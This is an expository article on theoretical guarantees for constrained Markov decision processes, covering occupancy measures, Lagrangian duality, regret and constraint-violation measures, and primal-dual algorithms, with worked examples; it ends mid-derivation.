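# Theoretical guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes

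## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what can be guaranteed about it?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step under uncertainty, collects reward, and must keep one or more costs below fixed limits. It adds these limits to the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a single objective. The MDP came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. CMDPs suit problems such as driving quickly without crossing the middle of the road, or running a wireless sensor network on limited average power. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also mentions fine-tuning language models, where developers want helpful answers without harmful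 ones.

The standard theory goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman studied a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput in a queue. Routledge's contents list for the book includes occupation measures, linear programs and Lagrange multipliers, which researchers still use.

A guarantee in this field is a theorem about an algorithm. For every problem in some class, it bounds how much reward the algorithm gives up and how far it exceeds the constraint limits after a given amount of computation or data. Papers can define "satisfies the constraint" quite differently, so two proofs that an agent does so may establish different things.

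### States, policies and values

An MDP consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state; any other policy is randomised.

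The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. In the discounted version the process runs forever and a factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards:

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

In the finite-horizon version an episode ends after H steps, all steps count equally, and the policy may depend on the step number:

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ]

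The expectation is over the starting state, the transitions and the agent's random choice of actions. A discounted value is at most 1/(1 − γ) and a finite-horizon value is at most H, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as an effective horizon.

A CMDP adds m cost functions c₁, …, c_m, again between 0 and 1 per step, and a limit b_i for each. Each cost has a value, which the same formula gives with c_i in place of r. The problem is to

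maximise V_r(π) subject to V_{c_i}(π) ≤ b_i for every i.

A policy is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and π⋆ denotes the best feasible policy. When there is only one constraint, we drop the index and write V_c(π) ≤ b.

### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of visits it makes to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted if the problem discounts. For a finite horizon, let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expected cost at step h is then the sum of c(s, a) q_h(s, a) over all pairs. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, adding up the steps gives

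V_c(π) = Σ c(s, a) q_h(s, a), summed over all h, s and a.

This derivation follows *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) and also works for reward. Total reward and total cost are therefore both linear in q, because each visit has a fixed reward and a fixed cost, and the policy affects the totals only through its visit frequencies. In the discounted case, q(s, a) is the sum over steps h of γ^h times the probability of visiting the pair (s, a) at step h, and V_c(π) = Σ c(s, a) q(s, a). Some authors multiply q by 1 − γ so that its entries sum to 1.

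Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. Visits to a state must come from somewhere, either from starting there or from arriving there. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, the condition is

Σ_a q(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) q(s′, a′) for every s.

Any nonnegative q that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, given by π(a | s) = q(s, a) / Σ_{a′} q(s, a′) in every state that is visited. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses the same formula to prove that memory does not help, because for every history-dependent policy, some stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same reward and costs.

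The objective, constraints and flow equations are all linear in q, so finding the best policy in a fully known CMDP is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. This linearity also gives strong duality, which means that suitably weighted penalties in the objective can replace the constraints without changing the optimal value.

### A one-state example

Suppose a constrained Markov decision process has one state, one step per episode and two actions. The risky action gives reward 1 and cost 1, while the safe action gives 0 for both. The expected cost may be at most 0.4.

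A policy here is a single number p, the probability of taking the risky action. Its occupancy measure is (p, 1 − p), and its expected reward and expected cost are both p. The best feasible policy sets p = 0.4 and has an expected reward of 0.4. Only two policies are deterministic. Always taking the risky action violates the cost limit, and always taking the safe action gives a reward of 0. If the limit is raised to 0.99, the best randomised policy has an expected reward of 0.99, but the best feasible deterministic policy still has a reward of 0.

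An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, which an agent can find by working backwards and picking the best action in each state. Efroni and colleagues point out that this method fails when totals are limited, because whether an action in one state keeps a total within its limit depends on what the policy does elsewhere. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits Altman with the general result that finite CMDPs have an optimal policy that is stationary but may have to randomise.

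With m constraints, a mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic policies is enough for optimality; the example has one constraint and mixes two policies. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints also limits the amount of randomisation along any single trajectory.

The best policy can also depend on the probability of starting in each state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with a left and a right state in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, starting on the right has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and the expected cost must be at most 0. If the process starts on the left with probability 0.8, the agent can move right from there with probability at most 1/4. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6, that limit rises to 2/3, so no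 single policy is best for both starting distributions.

People may not accept a car or a website that chooses its actions at random. The same post notes that randomising makes accountability difficult, but also proves that even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently on all large instances).

A more serious worry for safety is that individual episodes can have costs far above the average. At p = 0.4, every episode has a cost of either 0 or 1, so four episodes in ten exceed 0.4. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example with repeated decisions, in which an agent can either stop or continue and receive one more unit of reward along with one unit of damage. If expected damage is limited to c, the optimal policy continues each time with probability c/(1 + c). For c = 5, that probability is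 5/6, and the chance of more than five units of damage is (5/6)⁶, or about one in three.

### Slater slack and the baseline margin

The Slater slack ζ is the largest margin by which any single policy can satisfy all constraints at once:

ζ = max over π of min over i of ( b_i − V_{c_i}(π) ).

Slater's condition is that ζ is positive. In the example, the safe action has zero cost, so ζ = 0.4. An agent that has only estimates of its costs must aim somewhat below the limit, and the slack ζ measures how much room it has to do so. Many bounds have ζ in the denominator, so they become weak when ζ is small.

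The baseline margin d is the margin of a safe policy that the agent knows in advance. It can be smaller than ζ because the agent may not know which policy has the largest margin. For example, if the agent knows only that p = 0.3 is safe, then d = 0.1 although ζ = 0.4. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish the two and note that d never exceeds ζ. Both are measured over a whole episode, so a margin of 1 is large when H = 2 but small when H = 1,000.

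### What the agent can find out

The difficulty of the problem depends on the agent's access to the process. An agent with a known model has P, r and c in full, so the only difficulty is computation. An agent with a generative model does not know P but can query a simulator, which returns a sampled next state for any state-action pair. Mistakes in a simulator cause no harm, so researchers count the samples used and judge only the final policy.

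*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) defines two standards for that policy. Both require its expected reward to be within ε of the best feasible policy's. Relaxed feasibility allows the expected cost to exceed the limit by up to ε, so V_c(π) ≤ b + ε, while strict feasibility requires V_c(π) ≤ b. With ε = 0.05 in the one-state example, p can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45 under relaxed feasibility and from 0.35 to 0.40 under strict feasibility. Even strict feasibility limits only the expected cost, so an individual run may still exceed b.

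The agent gets the least help in online learning. It plays T episodes in the real process, always from the start, and sees only the states it reaches. Here it is also judged on what it does while learning.

### Regret and violation

Let π_t be the policy the agent plays in episode t. Regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best feasible policy:

Regret(T) = Σ_t [ V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) ].

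For the constraint there are two common measures. With several constraints, each takes the worst one.

Weak violation = Σ_t [ V_c(π_t) − b ]

Strong violation = Σ_t max{ 0, V_c(π_t) − b }

Suppose the agent in the example plays p = 0.7 in one episode and p = 0.1 in the next. The excesses are +0.3 and −0.3, so weak violation is 0 and strong violation is 0.3. Regret is also 0, because 0.7 + 0.1 is twice 0.4. If the agent keeps alternating, regret and weak violation return to 0 after every pair of episodes, even though the agent breaks the limit in one episode of each pair. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) warn of this pattern in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, and observe that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for having crashed the car into a wall. They therefore also use a strong version of regret, which counts only the episodes with less reward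 than π⋆ and equals 0.3 in the two-episode case.

A small strong violation implies a small weak violation, but the reverse does not hold. The weak measure is still useful when costs average out. If the limit is on average power use, for example, a day of low use offsets a day of high use. Weak bounds also suffice for someone who wants only a good final policy, because a mixture policy, which draws one of the stored policies at random at the start and follows it, averages their rewards and costs. Mixing p = 0.7 and p = 0.1 equally gives the optimal 0.4. The strong measure is the right one for harm that does not average out. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives stress on a power grid and automated anaesthesia as examples.

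The most demanding of these standards is zero violation. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines this to mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy satisfies V_c(π_t) ≤ b in all T episodes. Because the agent must be safe from the first episode, the paper assumes that it already knows a strictly safe policy.

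Zuo and Stradi use "hard constraints" to mean zero violation, whereas *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "hard constraint violation" to mean the strong sum, which may well be positive.

### What the limit binds

A limit may apply to the expected total over a whole learning run, which allows p = 0.7 in one episode and p = 0.1 in the next. It may instead apply to each episode's policy, which rules out p = 0.7 and makes p = 0.4 the best choice. It may also apply to each step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) requires every action the agent takes to have a mean cost below the threshold, so a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. With a threshold of 0.4, the risky action is never allowed, and the best attainable reward in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.

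Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations of the constraint. Some limit the expected cost at each step, averaged over the agent's randomisation, which would still allow p = 0.4. Others require the limit to hold with probability 1, either for the total cost or at every step, and these also rule out the unlucky runs that a limit on expected cost permits.

### How to read a rate

Most results are rates, such as "regret Õ(√T)", which means that regret is at most a constant times √T times some power of log T. Papers often also write out the dependence on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the horizon H and the slack. The symbol Ω marks a lower bound, which no algorithm in the class can beat by more than a constant factor.

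If the hidden factors were 1, a regret bound of √T would limit total regret to at most 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000. The limit on the total grows, but the limit on the average per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The average limit falls toward zero for any bound that grows more slowly than T, but the exponent strongly affects how fast. At a million episodes, √T is 1,000, while T^0.93 is about 380,000. Sample counts usually scale as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times the data.

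A rate for strong violation also limits the number of episodes with large violations. If strong violation over T episodes is Õ(√T), then at most Õ(√T/ε) episodes exceed the limit by ε or more, as *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states. If the hidden factors equal 1, at most 1,000 of 10,000 episodes exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, though the bound does not identify which ones.

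The factors in front of √T can be large. Liu and colleagues prove a regret bound with the leading term (H³/d)·√(S³AT) for their zero-violation algorithm. With 10 states, 5 actions, H = 10 and d = 1, this comes to roughly 70,000·√T. An agent can lose at most 10 per episode, so the bound improves on that limit only after about 50 million episodes. Such a theorem describes how regret grows in the long run but is a poor forecast of regret in a short run.

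### Notation

Papers differ in sign conventions as well as notation. For example, Müller et al. and Vaswani et al. require a useful quantity u to stay above a threshold θ. Setting c = 1 − u and b = H − θ turns this into a cost limit and leaves the slack unchanged. In the discounted case, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. Papers that minimise a loss need the same kind of reversal for the objective. The table gives the notation in the form "maximise reward, keep cost at most b".

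| Symbol | Meaning | Other letters in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| S, A | number of states, number of actions | |
| H | steps per episode | L |
| T | number of episodes | K |
| γ | discount factor | |
| V_r(π), V_c(π) | expected total reward and cost of policy π | J |
| b | limit on expected total cost | α, τ, ξ |
| q | occupancy measure | ν, x |
| λ | Lagrange multiplier, the price on each unit of cost | |
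| ζ | Slater slack | ρ, Ξ |
| d | baseline margin, never larger than ζ | τ − c⁰ |
| ε | permitted error | |
| δ | probability that the guarantee fails | |

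## Why does Lagrangian duality work although the problem is not convex in the policy?

The Lagrangian replaces the limit b on expected cost with a penalty. The designer subtracts a Lagrange multiplier λ from the reward for every unit of cost, which leaves an ordinary MDP. For most non-convex problems, this gives only an upper bound on the constrained optimum. In a CMDP the bound is exact, even though the expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure.

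### The linear program

In the discounted case, the best occupancy measure q solves

maximise Σ r(s, a) q(s, a)

subject to

Σ c_i(s, a) q(s, a) ≤ b_i for every constraint i,

Σ_a q(s, a) − γ Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) q(s′, a′) = μ(s) for every state s,

q(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The second line holds the flow equations. An optimal q gives a policy through the earlier formula π(a | s) = q(s, a)/q(s), where q(s) is the sum of q(s, a) over actions. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that this policy really has occupancy measure q. Substituting q(s′, a′) = π(a′ | s′) q(s′) into the flow equations gives

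q(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P_π(s | s′) q(s′),

where P_π(s | s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under π. These are S equations in S unknowns, and they have exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The true visit frequencies of π satisfy the same equations, so they must equal q(s).

The program also bounds how much randomness an optimal policy needs. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible set, where q has at most as many positive entries as there are constraints other than q ≥ 0, here S + m. Unvisited states drop out together with their flow equations, and each visited state needs at least one positive entry, so at most m positive entries remain beyond one per visited state. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proves that, even with countably many states, some optimal stationary policy uses at most m more actions than a deterministic one. With two constraints,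 for example, an agent need not randomise in more than two states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* has the matching theorem for long-run average reward, when every deterministic policy leads to a single set of recurring states.

### Averaging policies and averaging visits

A function is concave if its value at any weighted average of two points is at least the same weighted average of its values at those points. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 only if it turns right at two junctions in a row, and a wrong turn ends the episode. If it turns right with probability x at the first junction and y at the second, its expected reward is xy. Always turning right earns 1 and never turning right earns 0. The policy halfway between them, x = y = 1/2, earns only 1/4, below the average of 1/2, so the expected reward is not concave in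 the policy.

Averaging the two occupancy measures gives a different policy. The agent reaches the second junction half of the time and always turns right there, so the recovery formula gives x = 1/2 and y = 1, and the expected reward is 1/2.

The same holds in every finite discounted CMDP. The average of two occupancy measures satisfies the flow equations, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's reward and cost are the averages of the two original policies' rewards and costs. The set of achievable pairs (V_r(π), V_c(π)) is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the one-state example, where the risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the set is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

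### A proof of strong duality

With one constraint, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian over policies means solving an MDP with reward r − λc and adding the constant λb. Let D(λ) be the maximum. Every feasible policy has V_c(π) ≤ b, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward. Hence D(λ) ≥ V_r(π⋆) for every λ, and the dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this upper bound.

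To show that the smallest bound is exact, let v(x) be the highest expected reward when the cost limit is x, so that v(b) = V_r(π⋆). This function is concave. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits x₁ and x₂ gives a policy with a cost of at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 and a reward of (v(x₁) + v(x₂))/2. The best policy for the limit (x₁ + x₂)/2 earns at least this reward. The same argument works for unequal weights.

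A concave function lies below a straight line that touches it at b. Let λ⋆ be the slope of that line. It is not negative, because a looser limit never lowers the best reward. For every feasible limit x,

v(x) ≤ v(b) + λ⋆ (x − b).

Now take any policy π, feasible or not, and set x = V_c(π). Its reward is at most v(x), so

V_r(π) ≤ v(b) + λ⋆ (V_c(π) − b).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ⋆) ≤ v(b). Since this holds for every policy, D(λ⋆) ≤ V_r(π⋆). The opposite inequality already holds, so the duality gap is zero. With several constraints, the line becomes a plane with one slope per constraint.

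Slater's condition ensures that the touching line has a finite slope. If b were the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, v would start at b, and a general concave function may rise vertically at its edge, where no line of finite slope touches it. In a finite CMDP, v is piecewise linear, so a finite slope exists and feasibility alone is enough. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives a shorter proof for the finite case by writing the problem as a linear program and applying the standard duality theorem for linear programs.

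### The price in the one-state example

In the one-state example with limit 0.4, a policy is the probability p of the risky action, and the Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.4) = p(1 − λ) + 0.4λ.

| Multiplier λ | Policies that maximise L | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | p = 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | every p | 0.4 |
| 2 | p = 0 | 0.8 |

When λ < 1, the risky action's reward exceeds its penalty, so D(λ) = 1 − 0.6λ. When λ > 1, the penalty exceeds the reward, so D(λ) = 0.4λ. The two lines meet at the minimum, λ⋆ = 1, where the dual value is 0.4, equal to the best feasible reward. The multiplier λ⋆ is also the rate at which the best reward increases with the limit, so raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the best reward by 0.1.

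### How slack limits the multiplier

Let π̄ be a policy that satisfies the constraint with the largest margin, ζ. By strong duality V_r(π⋆) is the maximum of L(π, λ⋆) over all policies, so it is at least the value at π̄:

V_r(π⋆) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ⋆ (b − V_c(π̄)) = V_r(π̄) + λ⋆ ζ.

Rearranging gives

λ⋆ ≤ (V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π̄)) / ζ.

In the one-state example the right-hand side is (0.4 − 0)/0.4 = 1, which equals λ⋆, so no general bound of this form can be smaller. With several constraints, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) states the bound for any policy with a positive margin, so a designer who does not know ζ can use the margin d of a known safe policy instead. Since total reward lies between 0 and H, the multiplier is at most H/ζ, or 1/((1 − γ)ζ) in the discounted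 case.

Most later bounds depend on the slack through this ratio. To keep a safety margin of x below the limit, an agent can follow π̄ instead of π⋆ with probability x/ζ, which reduces the reward by x(V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π̄))/ζ. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, a margin of 0.01 can reduce the reward by up to 1 out of a possible 10.

The ratio also affects algorithms that learn the multiplier. Their analyses often bound the lost reward plus a constant C times the excess cost. Exceeding the limit by x can raise the reward by at most λ⋆x, so if C is larger than λ⋆, this also bounds the excess cost alone. The algorithm must therefore allow multipliers above λ⋆, for example up to 2H/ζ. The penalised reward r − λc multiplies errors in the estimated cost by λ, so these errors matter more when ζ is small.

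### Which other problems have no duality gap?

Altman's monograph contains the theorem for finite CMDPs; *LOLLA* (2026), which applies it to wireless links, cites it as Theorem 3.6. In a separate paper, Altman showed that the duality gap is also zero for countable state spaces under suitable conditions. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved the same for compact continuous sets of states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. Their proof uses the function v, as above, and an earlier theorem that the occupancy measures form a convex and compact set.

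*Constrained Markov control processes with randomized discounted cost criteria* (2014) used an infinite-dimensional linear program to obtain a zero duality gap in continuous spaces, even for unbounded costs. In 2019, Paternain and colleagues brought the result to reinforcement learning and extended it to parametrised policies such as neural networks, which leave a small gap that depends on how well they approximate arbitrary policies.

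The only fact about policies that the proof uses is that the achievable reward-cost pairs form a convex set. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applies this to deterministic policies. Their occupancy measures do not form a convex set, so the usual argument fails. But if no state ever has positive probability, either as a starting state or as a next state, deterministic policies achieve the same reward-cost pairs as randomised ones, because the agent can use the randomness of the state instead of randomising its actions. For example, suppose the agent in the one-state example also sees a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Taking the risky action whenever the number is below 0.4 is a deterministic policy with an expected reward and cost of 0.4. Noise in physical systems often meets this condition. In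 a finite CMDP, the duality gap for deterministic policies can be large. In the original one-state example, the best deterministic policy earns 0, while the dual value is still 0.4.

Duality is harder to establish for long-run average reward. In an example with two states, A and B, the agent may stay or switch in each state. Spending half of the time in A and half in B without ever switching satisfies the flow equations. No stationary policy achieves this, because an agent that never switches stays where it started, but policies that switch very rarely come as close as desired. The set of achievable occupancy measures is therefore missing some boundary points and is not convex. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, prove that the duality gap is still zero when some stationary policy keeps visiting all states except those that every policy eventually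 leaves. The achievable set then contains the whole interior of the set defined by the flow equations, which is enough to approach the constrained optimum, and all its corners, which is enough to maximise the Lagrangian. Their theorem needs only feasibility, and they use Slater's condition only to bound the multiplier. Whether duality holds for average-reward problems without this connectedness remains unclear.

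The argument still holds for concave objectives and convex constraints in q. However, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a duality gap can appear when the transition model is uncertain.

### Why the right price does not give the right policy

At λ⋆ = 1 in the one-state example, the Lagrangian equals 0.4 for every p. The policy p = 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.6, therefore maximises it as well as the optimal p = 0.4 does. An agent that knows λ⋆ and solves the penalised MDP exactly may still choose a policy that violates the constraint.

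Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ⋆, and show that not every maximiser is optimal. In their example, a robot monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or return. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal. If the weights on both regions are below 1, maximising the Lagrangian returns the robot to base at every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If one region's weight exceeds both 1 and the other region's weight, the robot stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy maximises the Lagrangian.

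This happens whenever only randomised policies are optimal. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic maximiser in addition to the optimal randomised policy. Ding and colleagues use the term "scalarization fallacy" for trying to replace a CMDP with an MDP that has a fixed multiplier. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same expected result against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but the only strategy that an opponent cannot exploit is to play all three equally often. Likewise, p = 0.4 is the only policy in the one-state example whose Lagrangian stays at 0.4 when λ changes.

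A maximiser at λ⋆ is optimal if it satisfies the constraint and its cost equals the limit whenever λ⋆ is positive. With one constraint, a designer can find such a policy by mixing two maximisers whose costs lie on either side of the limit, here p = 1 with weight 0.4 and p = 0 with weight 0.6. If the model is known, the designer can avoid this difficulty by solving the linear program for q.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, instead make the maximiser unique by adding a small reward τ for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. In the one-state example the maximiser becomes

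p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/τ)),

which equals 0.4 at λ ≈ 1 + 0.405τ. Each multiplier now determines one policy, but the policy is sensitive to errors in it. With τ = 0.01, the correct multiplier is about 1.004, and using 1 instead raises p from 0.4 to 0.5. A larger τ makes the policy less sensitive but, in general, moves it further from the optimum of the original problem.

### Adjusting the price while acting

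Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give up on finding one fixed policy. They treat the multiplier as part of the state and train a policy π(a | s, λ) that maximises the penalised reward for every λ. During training λ is just another input, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will do. In use, the agent keeps updating the multiplier after every block of steps:

λ ← max{0, λ + η (average cost in the block − b)}.

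Here η is a step size. The multiplier increases when the policy's cost exceeds the constraint threshold and decreases when the cost is below it, so its value reflects past violations.

In this run of the one-state example, η = 0.5, the multiplier λ starts at 0, each block is one episode, and the agent chooses the safe action in a tie. A risky episode raises λ by 0.3 and a safe one lowers it by 0.2. After four risky episodes λ reaches 1.2, and the agent then repeats the cycle safe, safe, risky, safe, risky. Two in five episodes are risky, so average reward and cost both tend to 0.4, although the agent never plays p = 0.4.

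For long-run average problems, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the average cost along the trajectory satisfies the limit with probability 1. The average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest possible difference between a step's cost and the limit. The theorem assumes a strictly feasible policy, exact maximisation of the penalised reward and unbiased cost estimates from each block. In a simulated monitoring task, four regions required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to agents that communicate to agree on shared multipliers.

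The guarantee covers only the running average. In the one-state cycle, weak violation stays bounded, but strong violation grows by 1.2 every five episodes. The agent has to keep updating λ for as long as it operates, because freezing λ returns it to a policy that may be unsafe or too cautious.

### Why the starting state matters

The best policy of a CMDP can depend on the starting distribution because the limit applies to the cost averaged over starting states, so low costs from some starting states can offset high costs from others. In the earlier left-right example, moving right costs 1 and starting on the right costs −1. If the probability of starting on the left rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the agent keeps the policy that was best at 0.6, its expected cost becomes 1/3, which is above the limit of 0.

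The dual of the linear program shows how the best value changes. With one constraint it is

minimise Σ_s μ(s) W(s) + λb

subject to W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

At the optimum, W(s) is the best penalised reward from state s. The starting probabilities μ appear only in the objective, so a solution for one starting distribution still satisfies the constraints for any other distribution μ′. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use this to bound the new optimal value without solving the problem again:

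V⋆(μ′) ≤ Σ_s μ′(s) W(s) + λb.

In the left-right example, solving with a 0.8 probability of starting on the left gives λ = 1, W(left) = 0 and W(right) = 2. With these values, the bound is twice the probability of starting on the right. If the probability of starting on the left is 0.6 instead, the bound is 0.8, which is exact. If it is 0.4, the bound is 1.2 but the true optimum is 1, because the constraint no longer binds and λ = 1 is too large.

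Tercan and Ozay compared this bound with two others on 100 random CMDPs with 100 states and two constraints. For the starting distributions furthest from the original one, the median gap between the dual bound and the true value was about 0.3% of that value. A bound from perturbation theory for linear programs had a median gap of 9%, though it also gives a lower bound. A third bound, from the concavity of the optimal value in μ, had a gap of 61% and required solving one CMDP per state plus one more.

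The old policy's costs must be checked separately, because a bound on the best value does not show whether that policy is still feasible. Tercan and Ozay also studied a pendulum that swings partly under water, with limits on submersion and energy use. The best policy for upright starts broke the energy limit under most other starting distributions. A pendulum that starts upright needs little torque, so the policy could use a lot of torque in states it rarely reached and still meet the limit for upright starts. Across 100 random starting distributions, the policy for upright starts stayed feasible and within 0.01 of the optimum in 33 cases, while the policy for uniformly distributed starts did so in 51.

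## Do primal-dual algorithms converge, and does the final policy obey the constraint?

A primal-dual algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier based on the policy's cost. The standard versions converge only on average, meaning that the mean reward and mean cost of their policies approach the constrained optimum, but individual policies can keep alternating between exceeding the cost limit and staying below it. Practitioners usually deploy the last policy, which guarantees about the average do not cover. Several modified algorithms have last-iterate guarantees, under which the final policy earns within ε of the best feasible reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε.

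Most results in this section are for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. Unless stated otherwise, the results assume that the algorithm can compute each policy's values exactly. Here T is the number of updates the algorithm makes, not the number of episodes.

### The natural policy gradient primal-dual method

A policy gradient method changes a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the policy's value fastest. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the action probabilities rather than in the parameters. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the natural policy gradient to update the policy in the NPG-PD algorithm.

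Let A_t(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s under the penalised reward r − λ_t c. This is the value of taking a once and then following π_t, minus the value of following π_t throughout. If every state-action pair has its own parameter, the updates are

π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp( η₁ A_t(s, a) / (1 − γ) )

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η₂ (V_c(π_t) − b), clipped to the interval from 0 to 2/((1 − γ)ζ).

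Here η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and the multiplier rises whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The upper end of the interval is twice the bound on λ⋆ that follows from duality.

With η₁ = 2 log A and η₂ = 2(1 − γ)/√T, Ding and colleagues prove that

average lost reward ≤ 7 / ((1 − γ)² √T)

average excess cost ≤ (2/ζ + 4ζ) / ((1 − γ)² √T).

Both errors therefore fall below ε after O(1/ε²) updates, and neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. The paper's bound for the ordinary projected policy gradient falls only as T^(−1/4), grows with the number of state-action pairs, and requires an initial policy that earns at least as much as π⋆.

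The constants in the NPG-PD bound are still large. At γ = 0.9 the reward bound is 700/√T, so guaranteeing an average loss of 0.1, out of a possible total reward of 10, takes 49 million updates. If the algorithm has to estimate values from simulated trajectories, the number of trajectories needed grows as 1/ε⁴.

### How the proof gets around non-concavity

The expected reward is not concave in the policy, so the usual convergence proofs do not apply. The proof for NPG-PD starts from the performance difference lemma, an exact formula for the gap between two policies:

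V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_s d⋆(s) Σ_a π⋆(a | s) A_r(s, a).

Here A_r is the advantage under π_t for the reward alone, and d⋆(s) is the discounted share of time that π⋆ spends in state s. Because these shares do not change during the run, the comparison with π⋆ splits into one problem per state, each with a fixed weight. In each state, the exponential update is multiplicative weights, a standard online learning method.

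The same formula holds for the penalised reward. At each update the penalised gap equals, up to constants, the decrease in relative entropy between π⋆ and the current policy (a measure of how far apart they are) plus a term that the improvement in penalised value bounds. When the gaps are added up, most of these terms cancel between consecutive updates. The cancellation is incomplete because the multiplier changes, but it changes by at most η₂/(1 − γ) at a time. This gives

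(1/T) Σ_t [ V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_t) + λ_t (V_c(π_t) − V_c(π⋆)) ] ≤ log A/(η₁T) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + 2η₂/(1 − γ)³.

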